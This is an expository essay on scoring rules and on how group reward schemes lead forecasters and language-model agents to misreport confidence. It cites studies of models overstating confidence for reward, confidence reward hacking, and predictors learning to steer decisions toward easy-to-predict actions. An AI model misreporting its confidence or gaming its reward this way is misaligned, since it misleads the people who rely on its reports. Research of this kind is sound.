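# How group reward structures break honest reporting among AI agents

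## Honest reports, scoring rules and the ways a group can be paid

People and programs often rely on an agent that knows something they do not, such as a meteorologist who has studied the pressure charts or a language model that has just worked through a problem and can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Either can state a probability, but nobody else can directly check that the agent believes it. Statisticians and economists have therefore long asked how to pay an agent so that it benefits from telling the truth. For a single agent paid only for its own forecast, a solution has existed since the 1950s. The payer waits to see what happens, then scores the forecast with a formula that gives the agent its highest expected score when it reports the probability it believes.

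*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents in which a coordinator uses each agent's stated confidence to decide which agents get more attention, computation or influence. An agent's reward in such a team may depend on the team's total score, on the agent's rank, or on whether the coordinator selects it. The guarantee that honest reporting is best for a single agent can then fail. The same agent with the same belief may gain by exaggerating its confidence under one reward scheme and by understating it under another.

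### Beliefs, reports and calibration

An agent's belief is the probability it assigns to an event, and its report is the probability it states. An honest report equals the belief, and any other report is a misreport. Miscalibration is a separate fault, in which stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. If a forecaster says "80% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on only sixty of them, she is miscalibrated whether or not she believed the 80%. Her record of reports and outcomes would be the same whether she honestly reported poor beliefs or inflated good ones.

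It is not obvious what should count as a language model's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree. A lie is then a statement that contradicts that answer and is meant to be accepted as true. This behavioural definition is debatable, but it separates lying from being mistaken, which ordinary accuracy tests do not. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy tended to rise with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

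*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) avoids the problem of measuring a model's belief by telling the model its true chance of success on each task. The experiment rewards the model when a user delegates the task to it, and records the confidence it claims. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had just been told it would probably fail. Poor calibration cannot explain this, since the model did not have to estimate its chance of success.

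### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

A payment rule that seems to reward accuracy can still reward lying. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a friend who forecasts tomorrow's weather and is scored by the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports these beliefs, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but if she reports a 100% chance of sun, it is 0.70.

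A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability p, reports r, and receives a payment S(r, x), where x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if reporting r = p maximizes the agent's expected payment under its own belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Written so that higher is better, it is S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)². Its expected value is

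1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero only when r = p. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 therefore expects a score of 0.84 − (r − 0.8)², which is highest when it reports 0.8.

The log score pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so the expected payment is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = p, zero at r = p and negative above it. An agent that believes 0.8 therefore again has 0.8 as its unique best report. The table compares both rules with the naive payment from the weather example.

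| Report, when the belief is 0.8 | Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.83 | −0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.83 | −0.545 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −∞ |

The bottom row shows the main practical difference. The Brier score is bounded, but the log score has no floor, so a single confident miss can outweigh any number of good forecasts. The log score also depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For events with three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property.

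There are infinitely many other proper rules. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove a general version of a result that goes back to McCarthy and Savage. It states that, up to technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve whose height at p is the expected score of an honest agent with belief p. If the agent believes p but reports r, its expected score is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at r. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so misreporting always lowers the agent's expected score. For the Brier score, the drop is (r − p)². For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

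The expected score is flat at its peak, so a small misreport loses very little. Under the Brier score, shading a forecast by 0.01 loses one ten-thousandth of a point on average. Any other part of the payoff that rises or falls even slightly with the report will therefore move the best report away from the agent's belief. As Zhou and colleagues put it, a proper score is truthful when it is the agent's only payoff.

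The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot choose the event it is forecasting. A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence can choose the event, because it picks the answer. Suppose its best answer has a 0.8 chance of being right. Giving that answer with honest confidence earns an expected Brier score of 0.84, but giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a perfect 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets.

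A simple repair is to add one point for a correct answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on correctness minus the squared error of its confidence (the Brier score). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Using the log score instead of the Brier score does not work. The expected reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65, so the model would do better by giving a knowingly wrong answer with confidence near zero, for a reward of about zero. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with the Brier version and 0.37 for a model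 trained on correctness alone. Accuracy barely differed (62.1% against 63.0%). A proper score, suitably combined with a reward for being right, can therefore train a model to report its confidence honestly when each answer earns its own reward.

### Five ways to pay a group

Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the scores of a group's members, each computed with a proper scoring rule. An organiser can base payments on these scores, or on the reports behind them, in several ways.

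| Reward | What agent 1 receives |
|---|---|
| Individual | Its own score, S₁ |
| Team-total | The sum of all members' scores, S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ |
| Pooled-forecast | The score of one forecast that merges everyone's reports |
| Relative | Its own score minus the others' scores, usually their average |
| Rank-based | A prize that depends on where S₁ stands among all the scores |

Team-total and pooled-forecast rewards both give every member the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early survey of learning in groups of agents, calls any such scheme a "team game" reward. Relative rewards can make budgeting easier because the payments can sum to zero. In a scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak, for example, each forecaster receives her own score minus the average of everyone else's. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) builds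 on that scheme. Forecasting platforms use a similar measure, the relative Brier score, which *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) defines as the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the crowd's. Public contests usually reward rank, and when only the top score wins, a forecaster can often raise her chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than she believes.

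Adding a term to an agent's payment leaves its best report unchanged if the report cannot influence that term. Suppose the payment is S(r, x) + h, where h may depend on the outcome and on the other agents' reports but not on r. The expected payment is then the expected score plus a constant, so the same report maximises both. Witkowski and colleagues rely on this fact for their contest designs, and it holds even if the agent thinks the others are better informed than it is. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a counterpart in machine learning, where reward terms outside an agent's influence drop out of its policy gradient, the quantity that gives the direction in which training adjusts the agent's behaviour.

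Now suppose that all agents report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. A team-total reward adds the teammates' scores to agent 1's own and a relative reward subtracts them, but agent 1 cannot influence those scores in either case. Honesty is therefore the best report under both rewards, and the agents report the same way whether the organiser has told them to help each other or to beat each other. I find this surprises people who expect competition to cause dishonest reporting.

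Having agents report in turn can also preserve honest reporting. In a market scoring rule, which Hanson introduced in 2003, each agent receives its own score minus that of the agent before it. An agent can't change the earlier report, so it still does best by reporting honestly.

The extra term has to be added, because multiplying or dividing the score by it can make a dishonest report the best one. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery note that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single event is 0.7 and an agent believes the probability is 0.8. The Brier skill score is 1 − (r − x)²/(0.7 − x)², where r is the agent's report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score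 therefore divides the squared error by 0.09 if the event happens and by 0.49 if it does not. Errors in the first case count more than five times as much, so the agent's best report is about 0.96. The distortion shrinks as the score averages over more independent forecasts.

A plain sum of separate scores is therefore harmless unless agents coordinate or one agent's report changes what another reports. Chun and Shachter (2012) prove in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that members who disagree can raise their joint payment, whatever the outcome, by coordinating their reports. If one agent's report changes a teammate's report, the teammate's score is no longer constant with respect to the first agent's report.

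### One forecast under three rewards

A small example shows how much that second possibility matters. An agent has accounted for anything its teammate knows and believes that an event has probability 0.8. The teammate starts with an estimate of 0.5, sees the agent's report r, and then reports the average of the two, t = (0.5 + r)/2. The Brier score applies to both reports.

Given its belief, the agent expects to score 0.84 − (r − 0.8)². It expects its teammate to score 0.84 − (t − 0.8)², which equals 0.84 − (r/2 − 0.55)² because t − 0.8 = r/2 − 0.55.

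Under the individual reward only the first expression counts, and the best report is 0.80.

Under the team-total reward the agent wants the smallest possible value of (r − 0.8)² + (r/2 − 0.55)². Setting the slope to zero gives

2(r − 0.8) + (r/2 − 0.55) = 0, so 2.5r = 2.15 and r = 0.86.

Under the relative reward the agent wants its own loss small and the teammate's large, so it minimises (r − 0.8)² − (r/2 − 0.55)². The slope condition is now

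2(r − 0.8) − (r/2 − 0.55) = 0, so 1.5r = 1.05 and r = 0.70.

| Reward | Best report | Teammate then reports | Expected payment if honest | Expected payment at best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.8400 | 0.8400 |
| Team-total | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.6575 | 1.6620 |
| Relative | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

The team player exaggerates because its teammate listens too little. An honest 0.80 brings the teammate only to 0.65, and it is worth giving up a little accuracy to drag that number closer to 0.8. The rival understates for the mirror-image reason: each step down costs it something but costs the teammate more. (With a pooled-forecast reward on the average of 0.5 and r, the agent would go all the way to 1, and the average would still reach only 0.75.)

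Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on who reads the reports. Based on the agent's belief, the team does better if the agent reports 0.86 instead of 0.80, so the organiser gets a higher total. Someone who reads only the agent's forecast and takes it at face value gets a worse forecast.

The size of the distortion depends on the weight w that the teammate puts on the agent's report. The teammate puts the remaining 1 − w on its own starting point, which lies a distance g below the agent's belief. The same algebra then gives an overstatement of w(1 − w)g/(1 + w²) under the team-total reward and an understatement of wg/(1 + w) under the relative reward. Both are zero when w = 0, as the rule requires. The team-total distortion is also zero at w = 1, because the teammate adopts the agent's report and the agent has nothing to correct for. The relative distortion keeps growing as w approaches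 1. At w = 1, the two reports are identical, so the relative reward is always zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one report over another.

These results assume the teammate follows a fixed formula. A teammate that knew the reward could work out that a report of 0.86 means 0.80 and discount it, and the agent could then respond to the discount. Finding where this process settles means finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

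The rule about added terms also applies to difference rewards, a common remedy that gives an agent the change in the group's score caused by its action. In the example, the teammate alone would have stayed at 0.5 and expected 0.75, so the difference reward is the team total minus 0.75. The agent's report can't change that 0.75, so its best report is still 0.86. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on sharing out credit in cooperative teams, proves more generally that subtracting a baseline that depends only on earlier agents' actions preserves the ranking of an agent's options. Such a baseline can make learning easier, but it leaves in place any incentive to misreport that the team reward created.

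### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs show what an agent that maximises its expected payment would do, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about what the agent knows and what others do. A scheme is called incentive compatible if honesty is each agent's best choice. Witkowski and colleagues note that earlier work on competitive forecasting applied the term to schemes in which honesty was best against fixed reports from the others. Some of those schemes reward misreporting once an agent thinks that the others' reports carry information about the outcome. A proof also doesn't show whether real agents will find the profitable misreport. In the team-total example, the gain is 0.0045 points, which a person or a model could easily overlook.

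Forecasting contests have real stakes and participants who want to win, but the organisers can see only what forecasters report, not what they believe. Sempere and Lawsen observe that most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open have blank comments. They suggest that relative scoring may be the reason, since sharing an insight helps rivals, but forecasters could also be leaving comments blank because they can't be bothered to write them.

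In simulations, the experimenter sets both the agents' beliefs and their payments, and can therefore measure a misreport exactly. But simulated agents usually learn by trial and error, and under a shared reward each agent's learning signal includes noise from the other agents' actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* discusses this problem. Because of this noise, a dishonest report may reflect a failure to learn rather than a reason to lie.

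Training runs show how a reward affects an actual language model, but they are limited evidence about honesty because training can change the model's beliefs as well as its reports. Damani and colleagues obtained a calibration error of 0.03 for stated confidence, which either kind of change could have produced.

Experiments with prompted agents are cheaper and can hold the belief fixed, but their interpretation depends on how the report is chosen. Zhou and colleagues run three versions. In the first, the model reads a description of the payoffs and reports unaided. In the second, it can also consult a tool that lists the expected payoff of each possible report. In the third, an optimising program picks the report. Only the first is evidence of how a model responds to an incentive by itself, and even there the model may be doing what the prompt seems to call for. The third is a test of the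 payment scheme, since the program would choose the same reports whichever language model had supplied the beliefs.

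## Proofs about rewards for beating other agents

An agent that receives its own score minus its rivals' average score still does best by reporting honestly, as long as its report cannot affect their scores. But if the highest score wins a prize, an agent may do better by reporting dishonestly. The prize is the same however large the winner's lead, so it can be worth accepting a lower expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

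### When only the highest score wins

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has probability 0.8, the second believes 0.9, and whoever scores higher wins a prize. If both report honestly, the second forecaster wins whenever the event happens, because 0.9 is closer to the outcome. The first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she believes has probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she believes has probability 0.8. Reporting 0.91 lowers her expected Brier score by about 0.012 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

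The second forecaster can respond with an even higher report. If a coin toss settles ties, both can end up reporting 1. Each then wins half the time, and either would win less often by lowering its report. With a single event, the higher report scores better if the event happens and the lower one scores better if it doesn't, so the size of the gap between them doesn't affect who wins. An organiser who receives two reports of 1 learns that both forecasters think the event is likely, but not how likely.

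A prize of this kind can also prevent the best forecaster from winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice never wins, even though her report is exactly right. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1 instead.

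### A bonus for winning on top of a score

Few forecasters care only about the prize. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled a forecaster whose payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating a rival, with a parameter setting the weight on each. They proved that she should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. They derived both her best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium when the rival also cares about winning.

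A simpler case shows where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose that the forecaster believes p, reports r, and receives (1 − w) times her Brier score plus a bonus of w if she wins. Suppose also that her rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. If the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below r, which has probability r. If it does not happen, she wins with probability 1 − r. Her overall chance of winning is therefore

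pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

This is also the probability that she can expect to have given to the actual outcome. The bonus thus works like the naive payment that tempted the weather forecaster to claim a 100% chance of sun. It pulls her report toward the nearer extreme while the Brier score pulls it back, and the two balance at

r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. With a belief of 0.8, her best report is 0.83 when w is 0.1, 0.875 when w is 0.2, and 1 when w reaches 0.4. With a belief of 0.5 she has no reason to exaggerate in either direction.

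If her beliefs are well calibrated and w is 0.2, the events for which she reports 0.875 happen 80% of the time, so she looks overconfident to anyone who takes her reports at face value. Lichtendahl and Winkler make this point in general, and add that a decision maker who adjusts appropriately for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. In the simple case the adjustment is p = 0.8r + 0.1. It requires knowing how much the forecaster cares about winning, which an organiser usually has to guess. It also fails at the ends of the scale. For example, every belief above 0.9 produces a report of 1, so the organiser can't tell whether she believed 0.92 or 0.99.

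### Why a deterministic contest cannot be strictly honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for awarding a single prize is strictly incentive compatible. A rule is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner, and strictly incentive compatible if every misreport lowers the forecaster's chance of winning.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a contest covers m yes-or-no events, and all the other forecasters report 0.5 for every event. The events can turn out in 2^m ways, and each report the remaining forecaster could submit wins in some set of these cases. There are only 2^(2^m) possible sets but infinitely many possible reports, so two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. If the forecaster believes one of them, she can submit the other without reducing her chance of winning. With a single event there are only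 four possible sets (she wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not), so any five reports include two that win in the same cases.

The theorem shows only that some misreport does as well as honesty, not that any misreport does better. A contest that always gave the prize to the same person would satisfy the theorem, and nobody in it could gain by lying. The theorem also allows a long contest to distinguish reports very finely, because the number of sets grows enormously with the number of events. It therefore doesn't settle whether the usual contest, in which the highest total score wins, becomes nearly honest when it has many events.

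Forecasters had long assumed that contestants report almost honestly when a contest includes many events. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. One forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while the others believe 0.5 for every event. If everyone is honest, the informed forecaster wins when more than 70% of the events turn out the way she thought more likely. If she moderates her reports to 0.7 and 0.3, she needs only 60%. She expects to be right about 90% of the events, so moderating lowers her expected score but makes her more likely to win. The paper proves that with 32 or more events, this hedge gives her a better chance of winning than any set of reports whose root-mean-square distance from her beliefs is within 0.04, provided that the others' reports are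 as close to their own beliefs. The contest therefore has no equilibrium that close to honesty, no matter how many more events it includes.

The incentive to hedge exists, but it quickly becomes tiny as the number of events grows. With 11 events, hedging raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning from 98.1% to 99.7%. With 32 events, it lowers her chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to about 6 in a million. Hedging also lowers her expected Brier score by 0.04 on every event, so if she cares even slightly about her score, she has little reason to hedge.

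A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive. She needs luck to win, so she benefits from more extreme reports, which make her total score more variable. When two rivals are well matched, neither incentive is strong. Monroe and colleagues prove that a forecaster reports almost honestly if she thinks her chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80% and is unsure enough about her rival's reports. Their bound on the distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many events. But if the forecasters differ in skill, a longer contest also favors the better one, until the weaker one no longer has a real chance. With more than two contestants, each must beat the best of all the others. Monroe and colleagues expect this to make even skilled forecasters exaggerate, though they have not proved it.

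*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to noise in the outcomes. An event with a true probability of 0.05 sometimes happens, and a reckless forecaster then beats a careful one. *WOMAC* proves that if the organiser could score reports against the underlying truth, honesty would be an equilibrium of the ordinary highest-score contest for a wide range of beliefs, including normally distributed errors with no prior lean. This result is compatible with the counting argument, because an underlying truth can take infinitely many values. The guarantee is also weaker, since honesty need only be a best reply when rivals are honest. Organisers never see the underlying truth, so WOMAC scores each forecaster against the average report of the most accurate other forecasters, but the paper does not prove that this substitute makes honesty an equilibrium.

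### Turning scores into chances of winning

A lottery avoids the counting argument. If the organiser draws the winner at random, a forecaster's chance of winning can change smoothly with her report, and honest reporting is her best strategy if that chance behaves like a proper score. All the forecasters' chances must also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Witkowski and colleagues show why forecasters would not always report honestly if each one's chance of winning were simply her share of the total score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and her rival reports 1. If the event does not happen, the rival's Brier score is 0, so the forecaster is certain to win with any report below 1. Her report affects her chance of winning only if the event happens, so she gains by reporting more than 0.5. An honest report of 0.5 gives her a 3/7 chance if the event happens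 and a certain win if it does not, which averages to about 0.71. A report of 0.8 raises her chance if the event happens to 24/49, and her average to about 0.74.

As with skill scores, the divisor depends on the outcome, so an extra hundredth of a point is worth more under one outcome than the other. (Some methods for training language models divide by a group's standard deviation instead.) Whether a forecaster does best by overstating or understating her belief depends on the rival. In the contest between beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the rival scores badly if the event does not happen. The total is then small and each point is worth more, so the first forecaster does best by reporting about 0.72, below her belief of 0.8.

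Multiplying a forecaster's score causes similar trouble when the multiplier depends on other forecasters' reports. Witkowski and colleagues analyse an earlier scheme for four forecasters in which the multiplier is larger when certain others report high probabilities. It is one of the schemes that reward honest reporting only when the others' reports are fixed. A forecaster who thinks the others have their own evidence expects them to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen. In the paper's example, her score is multiplied by 0.60 on average if the event happens and 0.45 if it does not, so if she believes its probability is 0.8, her best report is 0.843.

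*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) avoids both problems by subtracting the others' average score instead. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, report honestly and are scored with the Brier score. The first loses 0.03 if the event happens and gains 0.17 if it does not, so by her own belief she expects to gain 0.8 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.01. The second, by her own belief, also expects to gain 0.01. They are in effect betting against each other, and each thinks the bet is a good one. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* changes the formula slightly to imitate a betting market, and the new rule is no longer proper, although near-honesty remains an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

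Relative scores can be negative, and they pay everyone instead of choosing a winner. The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), which Witkowski and colleagues designed, converts them into chances of a single prize. With n forecasters and a proper score that always lies between 0 and 1, forecaster 1 wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (S₁ − the average of the others' scores).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, and her chance rises or falls with her relative score. No chance can fall below 0, and the chances always add up to 1 because the adjustments add up to zero. A forecaster's chance is highest when she reports honestly, for the same reason as under any relative reward. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

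The table shows the first forecaster's chance of winning under each method, by her own belief of 0.8, when her rival reports 0.9.

| Her report | Highest score wins | Share of total score | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.502 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.525 | 0.505 |
| 0.91 | 0.800 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.402 | 0.485 |

ELF gives a forecaster the best chance of winning when she reports honestly, but the advantage is small. Exaggerating her report to 1 lowers her chance by two percentage points, and with 100 forecasters the same exaggeration would lower it by only 0.04 points. The draw is also a poor way to find the best forecaster, because with n forecasters nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. Even a perfect forecaster competing against 99 very bad ones would win at most 2% of the time.

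For two forecasters and one event, this weakness is unavoidable. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no strictly incentive-compatible contest picks the better forecaster more often than ELF does, among contests that treat forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favour the more accurate one. They also prove that no smooth, strictly incentive-compatible contest that treats forecasters alike can always favour the forecaster with the higher expected log score, because the log score has no lower bound and a chance of winning cannot fall below zero. An organiser who cares about log scores has to use a bounded score instead, which can change who counts as better. For example, if an event has probability 0.001 and one forecaster reports 0 while another reports 0.1, the first has the better expected Brier score but an expected log score of minus infinity.

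### Lotteries over many events

With several events, ELF sets each forecaster's chance of winning the prize to the average of her chances on the separate events. Honest reporting is still her best strategy, even when the events are related, but her chance of winning still cannot exceed 2/n, however many events there are. For independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version, I-ELF. The organiser holds one ELF lottery per event, each worth a point, and the forecaster with the most points wins the prize.

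Honesty is best in I-ELF because a better expected score on one event raises a forecaster's chance of winning that event's point and lowers every rival's chance equally, and that point will sometimes decide the contest. The proof requires that the outcome of one event and the other forecasters' reports on it give her no information about the next, which rules out a contest with ten questions about the same election. It also requires scores strictly below 1, so that nobody is ever certain to win or lose a point.

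Over many events, I-ELF almost surely selects the best forecaster. If her average score exceeds each rival's by at least Δ, her expected lead after m events is at least mΔ/(n − 1) points. This lead grows in proportion to m, while the random variation from the draws grows only with the square root of m, so the lead eventually outgrows the variation. This requires events that provide new information. If every event were a copy of the first, a thousand outcomes would be no more informative than one, and no contest could reliably identify the best forecaster.

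I-ELF can need a very large number of events to pick a good forecaster reliably. Frongillo and colleagues prove that this number grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. In their worst case, one perfect forecaster faces n − 1 hopeless ones. She wins each point with probability 2/n, and each of the others wins it with probability slightly less than 1/n, so in a short contest one of the many hopeless forecasters is likely to overtake her by luck. For 100 forecasters, their formula guarantees a winner within 0.1 of the best average score, with 95% probability, after about 440,000 events. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the highest score would give the same guarantee after about 1,500 events. These figures are upper limits, and a typical contest might need far fewer.

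Their alternative allows slightly dishonest reports. It draws the winner with probability proportional to exp(η × total score), where η is a small positive number. The organiser again divides by a sum that each report affects, so honesty is not exactly best. But when η is small, a single report barely changes the sum, and any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do. For the same target of 0.1, Frongillo and colleagues set η to 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of beliefs. The required number of events then grows only with log n, as it does for honest forecasters in the ordinary contest. Their formula still gives about 166,000 events in the example.

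Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either lottery by 2025, and they think the randomness is an important reason. A contestant with the highest score would understandably object to losing the prize in a draw.

### When forecasts steer a decision

In all of these contests, the forecasts don't affect the events. When someone uses forecasts to choose an action, even a single forecaster rewarded with a proper score may have reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome and can take one of two actions. The first leads to it with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. She asks a predictor about both, takes the action with the higher forecast chance of success, and pays the predictor the log score of its forecast for that action.

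If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the predictor claims the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, she takes the second, and an honest forecast for that action has an expected score of −0.56. The second action is worse for her but easier to predict, so the predictor scores higher by lying. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem if she always takes the action with the best forecast.

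Hudson's solution is to make two or more predictors compete. Each forecasts the result of every action. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Each predictor then receives the proper score of its forecast for that action, minus the average of the other predictors' scores. This payment has the same form as Kilgour and Gerchak's. Hudson's method is unrelated to an earlier proposal by Lichtendahl and Winkler, also called joint scoring rules, which encourages forecasters to cooperate by sharing business.

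Suppose both predictors try the lie about the first action. The decision maker takes the second action, and each predictor receives zero because their scores are equal. Either one can do better by switching to an honest 0.5 for the first action. This favourable forecast leads the decision maker to take that action, and the predictor that switched beats the other by 0.22 on average. Overstating also fails. If both predictors claim that the second action has a 0.6 chance of success, the decision maker takes it. One predictor can then switch to the honest 0.25 and gain 0.25 on average, because the other's 0.6 still leads her to take the second action. Hudson uses these two moves to prove that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action that is really best for her, and all the predictors forecast that action honestly.

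The guarantee does not fully extend to the actions she rejects. Nobody sees how those would have turned out, so the predictors have no incentive either to lie or to be honest about them. How she combines the forecasts also matters. Averaging them works with two predictors, but with three or more, several may understate the best action so badly that one honest forecast cannot raise the average enough for her to choose it.

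Hudson also proves that, among schemes that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only a zero-sum scoring rule of this kind can provide the guarantee. Outside that class, the decision maker could let an expert choose the action and pay in proportion to how much she values the result, but she would then have to put a number on that value. She could also choose at random among all the actions, but people are reluctant to do this when some of them are terrible.

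Hudson's experiments used a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly initialised neural network. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes, and deliberately let the training signal include each forecast's effect on the decision, so that a model could learn to manipulate the decision. Models trained on their own score learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, which made them the most accurate about the actions actually taken. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision maker's utility kept rising.

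A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could not influence the decision. Hudson suggests that zero-sum training exposed the models to a wider range of actions, but did not test this explanation. The results held with the Brier score and with averaged forecasts. However, the experiments used a toy problem, and the proofs assume that every predictor knows the same true probabilities, so predictors with different evidence might behave differently.

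Competition secures honesty here, even though relative rewards can fail when one agent's report affects another's score. In the earlier example of a rival who listens, the agent's report changed only what the rival said, so the agent could gain by misleading it. Here the predictors report without seeing one another's forecasts, so a report can affect the others' scores only by changing the action. If that makes the outcome easier to predict, it does so for all of them, and the advantage cancels when the decision maker subtracts one score from another.

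The result also doesn't justify prizes for the highest score. A contest for a single prize is also zero-sum in the ordinary sense, but Hudson's payments depend on the margin between the scores. In the contest between beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the honest first forecaster expects to lose by 0.03 four times in five and win by 0.17 once. She comes out slightly ahead on average if the organiser pays her the margin. But if the organiser pays only for finishing first, she expects to lose four times in five, and she can reverse those odds by reporting a probability above 0.9.

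## Proofs about rewards shared by a team

Under a team-total reward, an agent that acts alone, and whose report no teammate sees, still does best by reporting what it believes. But teammates who agree on their reports beforehand can earn more than they would by reporting honestly. If the organiser merges the reports and scores only the result, an agent can gain by misreporting even without such an agreement.

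### Experts who agree on their reports

Chun and Shachter call coordinated misreporting "arbitrage" when it raises a group's total payment whatever the outcome. French had observed it in the 1980s. Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper score allows it when experts disagree about the probability of a binary event.

Suppose one expert believes an event has probability 0.4, another believes 0.8, and each receives a log score. Both report about 0.62 instead of their actual beliefs.

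| Reports | Total log score if the event happens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | −1.139 | −2.120 |
| 0.62 and 0.62 | −0.955 | −1.936 |
| Gain | 0.184 | 0.184 |

The figure of 0.62 comes from averaging the experts' log-odds, where the log-odds of a report r is ln(r/(1 − r)). The difference between the experts' total score if the event happens and their total if it does not equals the sum of their log-odds. Averaging leaves that sum unchanged, so any gain must be the same under both outcomes. There is a gain because moving both reports to the middle raises the worse forecast's score more than it lowers the better one's. Under the Brier score, the plain average also produces a gain that is the same under both outcomes. Both experts report 0.6 and gain 0.08 in total, and the gain grows with the square of their disagreement.

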